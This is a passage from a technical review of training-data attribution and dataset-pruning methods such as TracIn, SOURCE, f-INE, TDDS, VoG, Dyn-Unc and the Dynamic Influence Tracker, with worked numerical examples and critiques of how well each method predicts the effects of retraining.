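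TracIn ignores curvature between steps, but it isn't quite the same as unrolling with the curvature set to zero, because it uses the query's gradient at each step while unrolling uses the gradient at the end of training. This suits TracIn's purpose, which is to divide the observed fall in loss among the training examples, not to predict the final loss without one of them.

### Methods between the two extremes

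Exact unrolling is difficult for large models. Working backwards through training requires the parameters from every step, and the largest exactly unrolled model that Bae and colleagues knew of had 300,000 parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead update the gap as training proceeds, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, but each example studied still requires its own vector as large as the model.

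Bae and colleagues developed a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. For a segment of $K$ steps, it multiplies the example's gradient along a direction of curvature $h$ by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K h}}{h} .$$

This approaches $1/h$ in steep directions and $\eta K$ in flat ones. For the three curvatures in the table, it gives 0.993g, 3.16g and 4.88g, all within about 3% of the exact values.

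The formula also gives a reason for damping. Bae and colleagues show that it behaves much like $1/(h + \lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, which is a damped influence function. In the ten-step example, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the results are 0.83g, 2.5g and 4.76g. These are less accurate than SOURCE's results, but damping removes the huge error in the flat direction. Damping therefore accounts for how long training lasted, as well as making the Hessian invertible.

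Each later segment multiplies the effect of earlier ones by $e^{-\eta K h}$. If ten more steps follow without the example, less than 1% of its effect remains along the direction with curvature 1, but 95% remains along the one with curvature 0.01. SOURCE can therefore estimate how much a first stage of training still matters after a second stage on different data, whereas an ordinary influence function can't separate the stages.

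In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues used to divide each training step among its examples, belongs with TracIn. Its first-order version adds up gradient inner products over the run, and its second-order version also uses the Hessian to account for interactions within a batch. Neither version multiplies an example's contribution by the later factors of $(I - \eta H)$, so both measure the example's effect when training used it, not how much of that effect survived.

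Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if the learning rate decays suitably and training converges to a local minimum, the effect computed by unrolling converges to the influence function, except for a component along completely flat directions. That component depends on the history of the run. In a small regression predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training. The flat component hardly affected the predictions there, but it might for a large model that stops training early.

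### How well do the estimates predict retraining?

The linear datamodeling score is a common test of attribution methods. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and measure each model's result on each query. They add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the measured results. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly.

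Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the training data, and trained at least five models on each, for a total of at least 500 training runs per task. With scores from one trained model, SOURCE beat TracIn, influence functions, TRAK and a method based on the similarity of internal representations. With scores averaged over ten models, it came first on every task except CIFAR-10. Its lead was especially large when training had stopped early or had two stages, as expected from the curvature example.

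The SOURCE paper also tested whether the methods could find the training examples behind a particular prediction. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, it removed the examples that a method ranked as most helpful and retrained the model with three seeds. Removing the examples SOURCE picked caused more misclassifications than removing those picked by the other methods. This is stronger evidence than detecting wrong labels, because it measures the effect of removing the examples.

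Sindlinger and colleagues ran a different kind of test, using versions of GPT-2 trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find with a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. For test items that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

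The test items came in pairs or sets, such as "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than an incorrect one. The table gives the best result among three influence methods with the largest models.

| Removed material | Share of the top ten sentences that contained it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar constructions | up to 86% |
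| Restrictions on word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative context | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, in a general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | up to 26% |

Of the three methods, the one that compared gradients without correcting for curvature was consistently the weakest. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian using smaller matrices for each layer, did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from correlations between gradients, did best on facts. These results favour correcting for curvature when explaining a finished model, but the comparison didn't include projection scores or TracIn's sum over a whole training run.

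A sentence without the removed pattern could still have helped the model learn it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model choose "himself" over "herself", and many highly ranked sentences were related in this indirect way. Facts were harder to isolate. Filtering the Wikipedia data lowered accuracy on the facts it supported by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Of the ten Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked most influential for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities involved and 19% mentioned both.

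A method can do perfectly on this kind of test by matching words, without estimating any effect on the model. BM25, a standard text-search method that doesn't use the model, found sentences with the right reflexives 100% of the time. The retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but it doesn't measure the effect of each one. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed, so some differences between methods may be due to chance.

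### The effect of random seeds

Training twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different models. Removing one example from a large dataset often changes the result much less than changing the seed does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this explains why attribution methods seem so bad at predicting leave-one-out retraining. Removing the example may have a real effect, but detecting it would take many training runs.

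Suppose the loss on a query varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing an example raises it by 0.001 on average. It would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to make the difference twice its standard error. If the effects of 100 such examples add up to 0.1, the same calculation requires only two runs of each kind, although measuring the variation between seeds takes more runs. Needing fewer runs is the main practical reason to test groups instead of single examples.

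Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting the whole distribution of results across seeds, because an average can hide important effects. In a small regression, removing one example changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. They also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal would make a measurement less variable without changing its average much, and retraining confirmed this.

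Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *F-INE* that individual influence scores can be sensitive to the order of the training data. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. The first image scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later. TracIn, TRAK and influence functions all ranked examples inconsistently when the data order changed. This isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to explain one run, because the image may have had more influence when it came first. But it is a serious problem for someone using the scores to decide what to delete before the next run.

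Their alternative defines influence through a statistical test that compares many models trained with an example to many trained without it. The example is influential if a measurement, such as the loss on a query, makes it easy to tell which group a model belongs to. The score, $\mu$, is the distance between the centers of two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 1.

Training all those models would take far too long, so f-INE estimates $\mu$ from a single run. After each epoch, it measures how well the query's gradient aligns with the gradients of a random batch that includes the example and of another batch that doesn't. It subtracts the alignment in an auxiliary model to reduce the trend that successive measurements share, then compares the two sets of values.

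Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to a fine-tuning dataset, which made the model's responses about both subjects more negative. For the Biden instructions, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. Over three runs, the relative variation in scores was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

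This is good evidence that f-INE finds unusual training examples more reliably than LESS. It is weaker evidence about the effect of removing individual examples, because the experiment only compared models with and without whole sets of biased instructions. The method also uses variation between epochs in place of variation between independent runs, and the two may differ. Finally, a consistent score isn't necessarily accurate, since ranking examples by word count would also give the same result with every seed.

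On digits with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE did only 0.05% better than TracIn. A method can therefore find mislabelled examples well even if its individual scores change with the order of the data.

### From a projection score to a claim about removal

For one plain gradient-descent step, a projection score can support a limited claim about absence. If example $n$ was in the minibatch, its own contribution to its score is $(\eta/b)\|g_n\|^2$. Subtracting this gives

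$$s_n - \frac{\eta}{b}\|g_n\|^2 ,$$

the first-order fall in its loss if the step had left out its gradient and kept everything else the same. In the full-batch example with summed gradients, where the factor $1/b$ disappears, example 2 has a score of 0.8 and a contribution of 0.5 to its own score. Its loss would still have fallen by 0.3 without it.

Subtracting the example's own contribution at every step doesn't extend this claim to a whole run, because later steps may erase or amplify its effect. A rare example might also score lower than one with many near-copies, yet be the only source of what the model learns from it. Predicting the effect on a held-out example requires using the held-out example's gradient as the query.

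Retraining can show whether the scores predict the effect of removing examples in a particular setting. One should first choose which outcome to measure, because a score that predicts the loss on the removed examples may not predict the loss on held-out data. One can then retrain separately without a high-scoring group, a low-scoring group and each of several random groups of the same size. Matching the groups by class and gradient length helps isolate the effect of direction. If removing a group with equally long gradients but lower scores has the same effect, the projection predicts that effect no better than the gradient norm alone.

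Each condition, including the one with all the data, needs several seeds. Using the same starting parameters and minibatch order in every condition reduces the noise. One way to keep the order the same is to leave the removed examples in the minibatches but give them zero weight, without changing the divisor $b$. This also matches the definition of removal in unrolling. Deleting the examples from the dataset is closer to what people do in practice, but it changes the later minibatches and possibly the number of steps.

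Suppose the average held-out loss is 0.540 over five runs trained without the high-scoring group and 0.512 over five runs trained without a matched random group. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.01 for both, the standard error of the difference is about 0.006. The difference of 0.028 is more than four times as large, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it. Several random groups are still needed, because a single one might contain unusually unimportant examples.

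Comparing extreme groups can't show whether the scores rank ordinary examples correctly. The linear datamodeling score is a better test of this because its random subsets contain examples from the whole range. The projection scores should come from runs with different seeds than the retrained models, or they may do well on the test by capturing random details of one run. Averaging scores over several runs may also help. Bae and colleagues found that averaging over ten models greatly improved the predictions of SOURCE and influence functions.

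## Measuring how a sample's score varies over training windows

An example's score can rise and fall many times during training, so a ranking from one epoch may not hold at another. Zhang and colleagues used EL2N scores from a single CIFAR-10 training run to select 10% of the images, and the selection at epoch 10 clearly differed from the one at epoch 100. Their method, TDDS, ranks examples by how much their estimated contributions vary over many epochs.

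### The TDDS algorithm

TDDS needs one training run on the full dataset. Let $f_t(n)$ be the list of class probabilities that the model predicts for example $n$ in epoch $t$. The program records this list when the example's minibatch comes up, then compares it with the list from the neighbouring epoch to estimate the absolute size of the example's contribution. The derivation starts from the projection onto the epoch's update and replaces it with a loss difference:

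$$c_t(n) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\big|g_n \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\big| \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\,\big|\ell_n(\theta_{t+1}) - \ell_n(\theta_t)\big| .$$

Zhang and colleagues drop the factor $1/\eta$, treating the learning rate as a constant, and then replace the loss difference with a KL divergence.

Once there are $K$ contributions, the program measures their spread over the window:

$$R_t(n) = \sum_{\tau=t-K+1}^{t} \big(c_\tau(n) - \bar c_t(n)\big)^2 ,$$

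where $\bar c_t(n)$ is the mean over the window. This sum is $K$ times the window variance, which makes no difference to the ranking because $K$ is the same for every example. The window moves forward one epoch at a time, and a moving average combines the results:

$$R(n) \leftarrow \beta R_t(n) + (1-\beta)\, R(n) .$$

After epoch $T$, the program ranks the examples by $R(n)$ and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When Zhang and colleagues train on the reduced dataset, they multiply each example's gradient by its score.

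They use $\beta = 0.9$ and choose $T$ and $K$ separately for each dataset and pruning rate. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, they recommend these settings:

| Pruning rate | CIFAR-10: T, K | CIFAR-100: T, K |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70, 10 | 90, 10 |
| 50% | 90, 10 | 70, 10 |
| 70% | 80, 10 | 60, 20 |
| 80% | 30, 10 | 20, 10 |
| 90% | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

Scoring stops much earlier at pruning rates of 80% and 90% than at lower rates. The stated reason is that a network learns prominent features from easy examples first and more abstract features later, so early scores favour the easy examples that a very small dataset needs.

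The published TDDS settings for ResNet-34 on ImageNet cover pruning rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, but the main results also include 80% and 90%. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, had to choose their own settings for those two rates when they compared TDDS with other methods. They also used the CIFAR-10 settings for CIFAR-100. As a result, "TDDS" can refer to somewhat different scores in different papers.

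Zhang and colleagues introduced the moving average to save memory. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, so one epoch's predictions take about 5 GB at 32-bit precision. But the program can discard those predictions once it has computed the next change, and keep only a single number per image, or about 5 MB per epoch. This makes it practical to store the whole series for every example and try different windows afterwards.

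### Three examples with the same average

The table compares three examples over a window of five epochs, using loss differences as contributions. Each series has a mean of 0.3. The last column is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring epochs.

| Series | Sum of squared deviations | Sum of squared epoch-to-epoch differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
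| 0.5, 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

The variance ranks the quickly learned example first and the steady one last, whereas the average is the same for all of them. If all these changes are decreases in loss, the steady example would be removed first even though every example's loss fell by 1.5.

A sample's score can have high variance even if it changes smoothly. Here, the series with the highest variance, 0.72, is a smooth decline, while the one that jumps up and down has about a third of that variance. Variance doesn't depend on the order of the values, so shuffling the first series wouldn't change it. The epoch-to-epoch differences do depend on order, and the jumpy series ranks first by that measure. Reporting both measures lets readers distinguish a trend from fluctuation.

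Variance also depends on scale. Doubling every value in a series quadruples its score, so an example with large changes in loss can outrank one whose changes are relatively more uneven. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would remove this effect, but the ratio is unstable for examples whose loss hardly changes.

### What the absolute values hide

Now consider an example whose loss falls by 0.3 in one epoch, rises by 0.3 in the next, and continues to alternate:

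$$+0.3,\; -0.3,\; +0.3,\; -0.3,\; +0.3 .$$

Its absolute values are all 0.3, so it scores zero, like the steady example. If we keep the signs, its mean is 0.06 and its squared deviations sum to 0.432. The steady example's loss fell by 1.5 in total, while this one's fell by 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues got worse pruning results when they kept the signs. They argue that signed variance favours examples whose gradients often reverse, and that these examples make training unstable and slower to converge. That may be a good reason to take absolute values when choosing a dataset, but someone studying a training run may want to find those reversals, and can't recover the signs from a log of absolute values. The oscillating updates described earlier could cause such reversals if an epoch-long update still ended partway through an oscillation.

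### A divergence in place of a projection

The published algorithm doesn't use the loss differences in these examples. It uses the KL divergence between two successive predictions,

$$D_t(n) = \sum_c f_{t+1,c}(n)\, \log \frac{f_{t+1,c}(n)}{f_{t,c}(n)} ,$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. Zhang and colleagues get this formula by replacing the correct answer in their log-loss difference with the model's newer prediction. Their reason is that the log loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class. If a prediction over three classes moves from (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and the first class is correct, the loss stays the same, although the model now favours a different wrong answer. The divergence is 0.64.

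But this replacement changes what the score measures. With two classes, the numbers are as follows.

| Probability of the labelled class | Absolute change in log loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.182 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.004 |

Halving the size of a move from 0.5 roughly halves the change in log loss but cuts the divergence to a quarter, because the loss change is first-order, like the projection, and the divergence is second-order. The last row shows that the two measures can also rank examples in opposite orders. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the probability of the label, so the log loss changes nearly four times as much as it does between 0.5 and 0.6. The divergence is only about a fifth as large, because only 0.01 of probability moved.

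For a small update, the divergence has a precise relation to projections. Let $g_{n,c}$ be the gradient that example $n$ would have if its label were $c$. Then

$$D_t(n) \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_c f_{t,c}(n)\, \big(g_{n,c} \cdot \Delta\theta\big)^2 .$$

This is half the average squared projection over all possible labels, weighted by the model's predictions. For the move from 0.5 to 0.6, the two projections are about −0.2 and 0.2, so the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.04) = 0.02$.

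This average weights the actual label like any other, by the probability the model gives it. If that probability is 0.01, the label's projection gets 1% of the weight. The divergence measures how far the predictions moved, but not whether they moved towards the actual label or away from it. A projection score instead measures how much the update reduced one particular loss.

Zhang and colleagues report better results with the divergence than with the log loss at every pruning rate except 30%, so the divergence may well be the better choice for pruning. But those results concern the variance of prediction changes, and they don't show that the variance of projection scores would select the same examples or work as well. Anyone who wants the variance of projection scores should compute the projections directly or use the signed loss difference.

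### Does the proof justify keeping high variance?

Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically for choosing examples with high variance. They represent each epoch as a list of $N$ numbers, one per training example, where $a_{t,n}$ is the size of example $n$'s gradient in epoch $t$. They aim to reproduce these lists over $T$ epochs while keeping only $M$ examples.

In the supplement to their paper, Zhang and colleagues write each list as a combination of perpendicular directions. If each direction stands for one example, the reconstruction copies the numbers for the retained examples exactly and gives each pruned example a constant $b_n$. Its average squared error is then

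$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{n \text{ pruned}} (a_{t,n} - b_n)^2 .$$

The best constant for each pruned example is its average over time, $\bar a_n$. With that choice, the error is the sum of the pruned examples' variances. The total variance of the dataset is fixed, so discarding the examples with the lowest variance is the same as keeping those with the highest.

The algebra is correct, but the reconstruction doesn't describe training on the reduced dataset. A pruned example doesn't go on contributing its average. It contributes nothing, so $b_n$ is zero and its error becomes

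$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,n}^2 = \text{variance} + \bar a_n^2 .$$

Keeping the examples with the largest mean square minimises this error. In the table above, the three means are equal, so ranking by mean square gives the same order as ranking by variance. But an example that contributes 1.0 in every epoch has zero variance, so the published rule would discard it before any example that varies. Removing it leaves an average squared error of 1, compared with 0.234 for removing the quickly learned example that scored 0.72.

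A second gap is that the proof preserves a list of separate sizes, while training depends on the sum of the gradients, in which examples can reinforce or cancel one another. If two identical examples both have high variance, the rule keeps both, although doubling the weight of one would produce the same sum. Zhang and colleagues describe the original selection problem as NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known for solving it exactly in general. In the proof's version, though, each pruned example adds its own separate error, so sorting the examples solves the problem.

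The published method then departs further from the proof by replacing the gradient sizes with projections and the projections with divergences. It also multiplies the retained gradients by their scores, whereas the reconstruction leaves the retained examples unchanged. High variance may still be a useful criterion for pruning, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Which epochs count?

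The moving average gives the newest window a weight of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$, the last window gets 90% of the weight, the one before it 9%, and all earlier windows together 1%. In the CIFAR-100 setting with $T = 90$ and $K = 10$, 99% of the final score therefore comes from the last 11 epochs. The other 79 hardly affect it, although TDDS is meant to cover the whole of training. This may be why the best $T$ changes so much with the pruning rate, since $T$ effectively sets which short stretch of training determines the score.

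Moving averages often use the opposite convention, in which $\beta$ is the weight of the old score. The newest window would then get 10% of the weight, and the newest seven together would get just over half. Zhang and colleagues say that $\beta = 0$ gives a simple average, which doesn't fit either convention. With $\beta = 0$, the score would stay at its starting value under the printed formula and would reflect only the newest window under the opposite convention.

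The experiments may therefore differ from the formula, and the released code can show whether they do. The line that updates the moving average shows which weight the newest window gets. The code should also show whether it uses predictions from ordinary training passes, as the printed algorithm does, and whether it rescales for the learning rate.

### Variation that doesn't come from the example

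Dropping $1/\eta$ distorts the score because Zhang and colleagues lower the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve instead of keeping it constant. Even if an example's projection onto the summed gradient never changed, its loss differences would shrink with the learning rate. The effect is usually small within one window. In epochs 81 to 90 of a 200-epoch cosine schedule, the rate falls by about 11%. For an example with a constant projection and loss changes of 0.3, this would raise the score from zero to only about 0.001.

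A sudden drop has a much larger effect. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value after the third epoch of a five-epoch window, the same example's series becomes

$$0.3,\; 0.3,\; 0.3,\; 0.03,\; 0.03 ,$$

with a score of 0.087. Dividing each loss difference by its epoch's learning rate brings the score back to zero. Divergences are second-order, so they would need dividing by the square of the rate. Neither correction is exact when the parameters move far or the optimiser uses momentum, but a plot of the average contribution per epoch will show whether the schedule dominates.

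The order of the minibatches also adds variation, because the program records predictions as each minibatch comes up. For an example whose loss falls by a steady 0.3 per epoch, random shuffling alone produces an average score of about 0.07 over five loss differences, more than a quarter of the jumpy example's score. Random cropping and flipping add more variation. As with loss differences, a separate forward pass over fixed inputs removes both effects.

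Some of the variation in an example's score across windows comes from randomness in a single training run. One can estimate how much by repeating the training with different seeds and comparing each example's scores. Neighbouring windows from the same run can't provide this estimate, because two ten-epoch windows that start one epoch apart share nine of their ten values.

### Variance of input gradients

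Ranking examples by variation over time is an older idea than TDDS. In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) introduced VoG, which uses gradients with respect to the input. For an image, they compute the gradient of the network's raw score for the image's class, before scores are converted to probabilities, with respect to each pixel. They do this at several checkpoints, measure how much each pixel's gradient varies across them, and average over the pixels. To compare the result with those of other images in the same class, they subtract the class mean and divide by the class standard deviation.

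VoG is high when the pixels that matter for an image's classification change during training. It doesn't measure how much the image changed the parameters or how much its loss fell. In a linear classifier, the input gradient of a class score is that class's weight vector, which is the same for every image, so VoG would give all images in a class identical scores even if their losses and parameter gradients were very different.

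In deeper networks, the scores do differ between images. Agarwal and colleagues first tested VoG on two clusters of two-dimensional points, using a network with one hidden layer. The points nearest the boundary between the classes scored highest. On the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet, low-scoring images tended to show the object clearly against a plain background, while high-scoring images were more likely to have cluttered backgrounds, unusual angles or partly hidden objects.

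These results apply to scores computed over all of training or its last few epochs. When Agarwal and colleagues used only the first three epochs, images with high VoG instead had lower error rates on all three datasets. They attribute this to the network learning mainly from easy examples early in training and from difficult ones later.

VoG can also use the predicted class instead of the true one, so it works on unlabelled data. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) adapts it to text by replacing the pixels with input embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words or parts of words.

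### Variance of the predicted probability

Dyn-Unc, short for dynamic uncertainty, comes from *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (2023) and needs no gradients. It uses the probability $p_t(n)$ that the model gives to the example's label in epoch $t$. In each window of $J$ epochs, it takes the standard deviation

$$U_k(n) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{j=0}^{J-1} \big(p_{k+j}(n) - \bar p_k(n)\big)^2} ,$$

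where $\bar p_k(n)$ is the mean over the window, and then averages the result over all the windows. Every window has the same weight, so the score covers the whole run far more evenly than TDDS does with a weight of 0.9 on the newest window.

Dyn-Unc measures the spread of a sample's predictions, while TDDS measures the spread of the changes between them. A sample whose prediction improves steadily can therefore have a high Dyn-Unc score and a low TDDS score.

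Cho and colleagues combine this spread with the average prediction in a score called DUAL, which multiplies each window's standard deviation by $1 - \bar p_k(n)$ to give more weight to examples that the model still predicts poorly. They introduced it because Dyn-Unc gave misleading results when they stopped training early. On ImageNet, many examples with the highest Dyn-Unc scores after 60 epochs were well learned by epoch 90. Cho and colleagues also prove, for a linear classifier with two training points and a small learning rate, that DUAL starts to favour the point closer to the decision boundary earlier than variance alone does.

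The table compares the measures on the three earlier series, treating all six records as a single window. Each example starts with a loss of 1.6 in a two-class model. If every change is a fall in loss, each example's predicted probability rises from 0.20 to 0.90 over the six records.

| Falls in loss | TDDS with loss differences | TDDS with divergences | Mean probability | Dyn-Unc | DUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
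| 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.065 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 throughout | 0 | 0.013 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.023 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Dyn-Unc gives the three examples nearly the same score because their predictions all cover the same range. DUAL ranks the quickly learned example last, whereas both versions of TDDS rank it first. The steady example scores zero when TDDS uses loss differences, but not when it uses divergences. Equal falls in log loss raise the predicted probability by more as the prediction improves, so the example's divergences grow from 0.014 to 0.153.

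### Mapping the mean and the spread

Dataset cartography (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) plots each example by the mean and standard deviation of the probability the model assigns to its label during training. Examples with a high mean and a low standard deviation are easy to learn, since the model predicts them correctly from early on. Those with a low mean and a low standard deviation are hard to learn, and those with a high standard deviation are ambiguous.

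Cho and colleagues made such a map for ImageNet and found that the examples form a crescent. Part of that shape arises because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can be high only when its mean is near the middle of that range. If the mean is 0.95, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.22, compared with 0.5 for a mean of 0.5.

The map also changes during training. An example typically starts with a low mean and a low spread. Both rise as the model learns the example, and the spread shrinks once the model predicts it consistently. Easy examples go through this before difficult ones. An example's position therefore depends partly on when training stopped, and an "ambiguous" example may only be one the model was still learning.

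### Useful, ambiguous or mislabelled?

High variance has several possible causes, and the number itself doesn't show which one applies. Consider the probability that a model gives to the labels of three examples over five epochs:

| Example | Predicted probability of the label | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled, difficult | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
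| Mislabelled, then memorised | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

All three examples have the same Dyn-Unc score and map position. The ambiguous example has the same five values as the others but in a different order, so the changes between epochs can identify it. Its log loss changes by an average of 1.64 per epoch, compared with 0.55 for the others. But the TDDS rule measures only the variation around that average. Applied to loss differences, it gives the ambiguous example a score of 0.28 and the other two 0.35.

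The model is learning the labels of both the difficult example and the mislabelled one, and their series are identical, so no calculation on these five predictions can tell them apart.

Cho and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100 at random and trained for 30 epochs. At that stage, most of the mislabelled images had both a low mean and a low spread, because the model had not yet started to fit them. The half of the dataset that their method kept included only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled images. They warn that the same images may look uncertain later, when the network memorises them. A wrong label can therefore show up as a low spread early in training or a high spread near the end.

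This approach depends on measuring at the right stage of training, and it detects random label errors more easily than systematic ones. If annotators regularly confuse two similar classes, the model may learn the wrong labels as early as the right ones. A rare but correctly labelled example could also keep a low mean and a low spread for many epochs, so it would appear among the errors on the map.

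Agarwal and colleagues also shuffled 20% of the labels in both CIFAR datasets and trained until the network had memorised them all. The average VoG of the shuffled examples differed from that of the rest (p < 0.001), but a difference in averages is weak evidence about individual images. With 10,000 shuffled examples and 40,000 others, a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations would reach this significance level, and two groups that close overlap almost completely. A more informative test would compare the share of wrong labels among the highest-scoring images with the 20% expected from a random selection.

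For real data, someone has to look at the examples. They should inspect low-variance images that the model keeps getting wrong as well as high-variance ones, since label errors that the model hasn't memorised will be among the low-variance images. Comparing the label with the prediction of a model that never trained on that example can also help, because that model can't have memorised the label. If it confidently predicts another class, the label is worth checking, though the model may be wrong.

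## What changing scores reveal about training

The variance of an example's scores does not depend on their order, and TDDS also discards their signs. Keeping the whole series of signed scores preserves both. The table shows four made-up series over six training windows.

| Pattern | Projection score in each window | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Early learning | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.6 |
| Late learning | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.6 |
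| Steady contribution | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Repeated reversal | 0.9, −0.4, 0.8, −0.5, 0.9, −0.1 | 1.6 |

To first order, all four examples' losses fell by the same amount over the run. Each pattern has an obvious interpretation, but the scores alone can't rule out others.

### Four patterns and their rival explanations

A score that starts high and fades suggests that the model learned the example quickly, but it can also have other causes. Most losses fall fastest at the start of training, and a shrinking learning rate lowers every example's score. Subtracting the average score in each window removes much of this shared trend. A score can also fade because other examples' gradients have come to balance the example's own, as they do at a minimum. In that case the example's final loss may still be high, whereas it will be low if the model learned the example.

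A late rise in an example's score may mean that the model had to learn something simpler first, or that it is memorising a wrong label. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2021) tracked the effect of wrong labels with a formula that describes how extremely wide networks train. With 40% of the training labels flipped, the most influential training images for most test images were at first correctly labelled. Mislabelled images later became the most influential, and their influence declined once the model had fitted them.

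One can separate the two explanations by leaving the example out of training and still scoring it. If its loss still falls late in the run, the model is learning something from other examples that also applies to this one. If the loss falls only when the example is in the training set, the model is memorising it. The label may still be correct, since a model can also need to memorise rare examples. Ten runs that each hold out a different tenth of the dataset provide this comparison for every example.

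Steady positive scores may mean the model gradually learns more about the example, but they can also come from a change that helps almost every example. For instance, doubling all of a classifier's raw outputs lowers the log loss on every example it classifies correctly, without changing any predictions. Rescaling the outputs to the same average size at each checkpoint shows how much of the fall in loss remains. Scores can also look steady because long windows average out reversals, so it helps to repeat the calculation with shorter windows.

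Repeated reversals have at least three possible causes:

- The example's loss drops when its own minibatch comes up and drifts back while the model trains on others.
- The steps are too long for a sharply curved direction, so the parameters overshoot.
- The model is learning something that conflicts with the example.

Restarting training from a checkpoint just before a score reverses can help distinguish between possible causes. If a new minibatch order changes when the reversal happens, the order probably caused it. If the reversal disappears with half the learning rate and twice as many steps, overshooting is more likely. If the reversal persists under both changes, that suggests a conflict with other examples.

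### How common are the patterns?

Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, looked for similar patterns by retraining. For each of 256 randomly chosen training examples, they repeated each of 20 epochs without that example and recorded how the loss changed. The effect of removing any example shrank as the model converged, so they standardised the values within each epoch. They fitted a straight line to each example's values across epochs and sorted the examples by the line's slope, its statistical significance and the amount of fluctuation.

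| Pattern | Share of examples across ten combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Stable | 65% to 98% |
| More influential early | 0.3% to 12% |
| More influential late | 1% to 21% |
| Highly fluctuating | 0.8% to 10% |

The stable group is probably so large partly because the sorting rules don't depend on the average size of an example's influence. An example that hardly matters in any epoch therefore counts as stable. An example whose influence peaks halfway through training may also count as stable if its influence has no overall slope.

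The group sizes varied a lot between random seeds. For a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the late group averaged 12% of the examples over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. These averages don't show whether the same examples fell into the same group in every run.

Xu and Wu actually removed the examples, so their experiment is good evidence that influence can change during training, but weak evidence about how often it changes in large models. All the models in this experiment chose between two classes, such as the digits 1 and 7, and the one they call a deep neural network had two hidden layers of eight units each.

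The patterns also differ from a series of projection scores. Xu and Wu measured how an example affected the model's loss in general, while a projection score measures how the update affected the example's own loss. A model can learn an example late even if that example influences others early.

### Influence within a training window

Retraining for every example and epoch takes too much computation for most purposes, so the Dynamic Influence Tracker (DIT) estimates the effects by unrolling. Let $d_t$ be the difference in parameters at step $t$ between a run that never uses the example and the actual run. The example's influence between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

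$$q_{t_2} \cdot d_{t_2} - q_{t_1} \cdot d_{t_1} ,$$

where $q_t$ is the gradient of whatever one wants to measure, such as the test loss. Each term estimates how much the example's absence has raised the test loss by that step, and the difference is the part that arose within the window.

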